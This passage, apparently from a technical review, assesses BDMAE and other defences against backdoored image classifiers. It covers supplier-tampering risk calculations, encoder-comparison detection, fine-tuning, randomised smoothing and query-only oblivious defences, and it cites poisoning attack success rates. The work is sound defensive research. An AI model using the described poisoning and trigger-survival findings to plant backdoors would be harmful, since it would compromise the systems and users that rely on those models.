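Li and colleagues suggest checking the diffusion model for a backdoor by having it generate images from almost pure noise and measuring how varied their predicted labels are. A model with a backdoor for one target label should produce images with that label unusually often. In a test with ten clean and ten tampered models, the check clearly separated the two groups when the attacker had a target label, but the groups overlapped when the attacker only wanted to cause errors. The check does not transfer directly to BDMAE, because an MAE needs visible patches and can't generate images from noise.

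### Two suppliers or one

Another reply is that an attacker may now have to compromise two supply chains instead of one. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this helps. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering a tampered model, and an honest restorer removes every trigger. The table gives the chance that an attacker can exploit the user's system:

| | Attacker needs both models | Tampered restorer is enough |
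|---|---|---|
| No restorer | 5% | 5% |
| Restorer from an independent supplier | 0.25% | 5% |
| Both models from one supplier, which tampers with both or neither | 5% | 5% |

If the attacker needs both models and the suppliers are independent, the risk falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. It may be even lower, because two unrelated attackers would probably choose different triggers, and a restorer that preserves one trigger might remove the other.

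If a tampered restorer is enough for an attack, as in the tests by Li's team, the user's safety depends entirely on the restorer. A clean restorer makes the classifier's backdoor harmless, but a tampered one creates a vulnerability even if the classifier is clean. The defence has therefore only moved the problem, and if the restorer also has a 5% chance of having been tampered with, the risk stays at 5%. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile. If the restorer's supplier has only a 1% chance of delivering a tampered model, the risk falls to 1%.

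Real restorers also miss some triggers. With independent suppliers, the risk is then

R = pq + p(1 − q)m + (1 − p)qh

Here p is the chance that the classifier is tampered with, and q is the chance that the restorer is. m is the chance that a trigger survives an untampered restorer, and h is the chance that a tampered restorer lets an attacker exploit an untampered classifier.

Suppose p = 5%, q = 1% and m = 30%. This value of m is within the range of average attack success rates that Yu and colleagues measured after BDMAE. The total risk is then about 1.5% if h is 0 and 2.5% if h is 1. In both cases, about 1.5 percentage points come from triggers that an untampered restorer fails to remove. An attacker who chose a global trigger that nearly always survives would raise that part to almost 5 points. With these numbers, the triggers BDMAE misses add more risk than possible tampering with the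 MAE.

Suppliers are also rarely fully independent. The classifier and the restorer may come from the same download site or depend on the same web images. Suppose an attack requires tampering with both models, each has a separate 5% chance of being tampered with, and a shared event has a 1% chance of corrupting both. The risk is then 1% + 0.99 × 0.25%, or about 1.25%. That is five times the 0.25% risk with independent suppliers, and most of it comes from the shared event.

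In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) detect tampering by comparing encoders from independent suppliers. Their method gives the same image to a suspect encoder and to several reference encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. It relies on evidence that large vision models trained separately come to represent images similarly. If the suspect encoder's output does not fit those of the references, the method treats the input as triggered. It can also correct the output to fit them.

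Chen and colleagues train a network to compute an "energy", which is low when the outputs fit together and high when they do not. For an ideal energy function, they prove that

average energy of mismatched outputs − average energy of matched outputs ≥ I(Zˢ; Zʳ)

Outputs are matched if they come from the same image and mismatched otherwise. The mutual information I(Zˢ; Zʳ) measures how much the references' outputs reveal about the suspicious encoder's output on clean images. The more information the outputs share, the easier it is to detect a mismatch.

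The proof concerns outputs from unrelated images, so it applies to a backdoor only if the trigger makes the encoder's output similarly unrelated to the image's real content. It also assumes that the references are, in the paper's words, "clean, uncorruptible". If the suspicious encoder and the references were trained on the same poisoned web images, they might all produce the attacker's answer. A user could similarly compare several restorers from different suppliers, but Chen's team tested only encoders.

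### Turning the trusted model into a classifier

A user who trusts a pretrained vision model enough to clean every image with it might do better to replace the suspicious classifier with one built on that model. Kaiming He and colleagues developed the MAE for building classifiers, and according to *MAGE* even a simple classifier on its encoder was 75.1% accurate on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ResNets that BDMAE protected with the Large MAE correctly labelled only 69.5% of clean images from ImageNet100, which has just 100 classes. Fine-tuning the MAE looks like the better option for someone with enough labelled photographs.

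A cloud customer usually doesn't have the labelled images needed to train a replacement classifier. ImageNet100 has about 1,300 labelled training images per class, or 130,000 in all. To replace the face classifier in the BDMAE tests, the customer would need labelled photographs of 170 people. The provider may also have trained its classifier on private records that no customer could obtain. BDMAE lets the customer keep using a classifier trained on such data.

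Fine-tuning also brings back the original risk if someone else supplies the labelled data. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using a trigger that covered 0.05% of each enlarged image, 89.4% of attacks on the resulting classifier succeeded. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) addresses settings where both the pretrained encoder and the labelled data may be poisoned. Its method first selects a small set of training images whose neighbours stay much the same from one layer of the network to the next. It then keeps the parts of the encoder that seem reliable for the task and gradually adds more training data. The user has to take less on trust, but still needs a labelled dataset and control over training.

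Models such as CLIP weaken the reply that customers have no data, because they can classify images given only the names of the possible labels, which any customer knows. For everyday objects or breeds of dog, a customer who trusts CLIP may not need the suspicious classifier at all. The case for BDMAE is stronger when a general model has not learned the labels, such as the names of a company's employees.

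### Testing on the restorer's own training data

BDMAE's tests may also be unfair to blurring, ShrinkPad and PatchCleanser, which add no pretrained network. For the three ImageNet subsets, the MAE has already been trained on photographs of the same classes. It is unlikely to have memorised the 50 test images per class, because they probably come from ImageNet's validation set, on which it was not trained.

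This advantage did not make BDMAE the best method on every measure. On ImageNet100, these were the averages over the six patch triggers:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BDMAE with Large | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| ShrinkPad, strong version | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| PatchCleanser, modified version | 52.1% | 78.0% |

BDMAE did better than ShrinkPad on triggered images and better than PatchCleanser on clean ones. Neither of those methods used a pretrained restorer, so the comparison does not show how much of BDMAE's result comes from its search for triggers and how much comes from the MAE's pretraining on ImageNet.

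On VGGFace2, whose face photographs are not part of ImageNet, BDMAE with the Large MAE lowered clean accuracy by about 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 on ImageNet10. BDMAE can therefore work reasonably well on photographs the MAE was not pretrained on. But faces against ordinary backgrounds are closer to ImageNet than X-rays or satellite images are, and none of the six datasets contains either. A stricter comparison would include such images, or give every defence access to the same pretrained model.

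Most users probably have a classifier without a backdoor. BDMAE with the Large MAE lowered the accuracy of such a ResNet from 82.7% to 69.8% on clean ImageNet100 images, and from 93.8% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10. These users lose accuracy and also take on the risk of a tampered restorer.

### What other defences have to trust

Simple transformations require no trust in another model or dataset, but often give little protection. When Salem and colleagues cropped images before classification, their attacks still succeeded on 73.2% to 89.2% of triggered images. As an alternative, they trained their own autoencoder, which avoided relying on an outside supplier but required clean images.

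Clean data is the most common requirement. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reviews methods that repair the classifier and finds that most of the leading ones assume the defender has an additional set of suitable images. Several search for patterns that act like triggers, then retrain the classifier to ignore those patterns. REFINE and CleanSight also need clean examples. Users can be fairly sure of images they collect themselves, but if they download the images, they are relying on another supplier.

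Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee but still depend on a trustworthy model. Randomised smoothing protects against adversarial perturbations by adding random noise to an image many times and returning the most frequent label. If the most likely label has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has p_B, no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

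can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, R is about 0.64. Denoised smoothing adds a network that removes the noise before classification, which makes the method work with ordinary classifiers.

The guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier together, and ensures only that the label will not change, not that it is correct. Li and colleagues measured how often the system returned the correct label with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. A tampered denoiser lowered this rate from 59.8% to 8.7% on triggered CIFAR-10 images, but only from 61.4% to 59.8% on clean images.

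Even if the denoiser has not been tampered with, the radius is too small to cover most backdoor triggers. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √3, or about 1.7.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) replaces trust in a second model with an assumption about the task. Its methods remove backdoors without detecting them and, like BDMAE, only need to query the suspicious model. The proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical rule, at least approximately, such as a linear or polynomial function of the input.

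A standard example from computer science illustrates the principle. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits and the correct label h is linear, which means that

h(x) = h(x ⊕ r) ⊕ h(r)

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. To label an input x, the user picks a random string r, asks the model to label x ⊕ r and r, and combines the two answers. Each query taken alone is a completely random string, so a trigger in x has no influence on it. If the model is wrong on 1% of all possible inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new random strings and taking the majority answer makes an error less likely still.

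This removes the backdoor no matter how cleverly the attacker hid it, and the user needs neither a restorer nor clean data. But nobody knows a comparably simple rule for labeling a photograph correctly from its pixels. A picture of a dog added to a random image has no correct label, so the two answers could not be combined.
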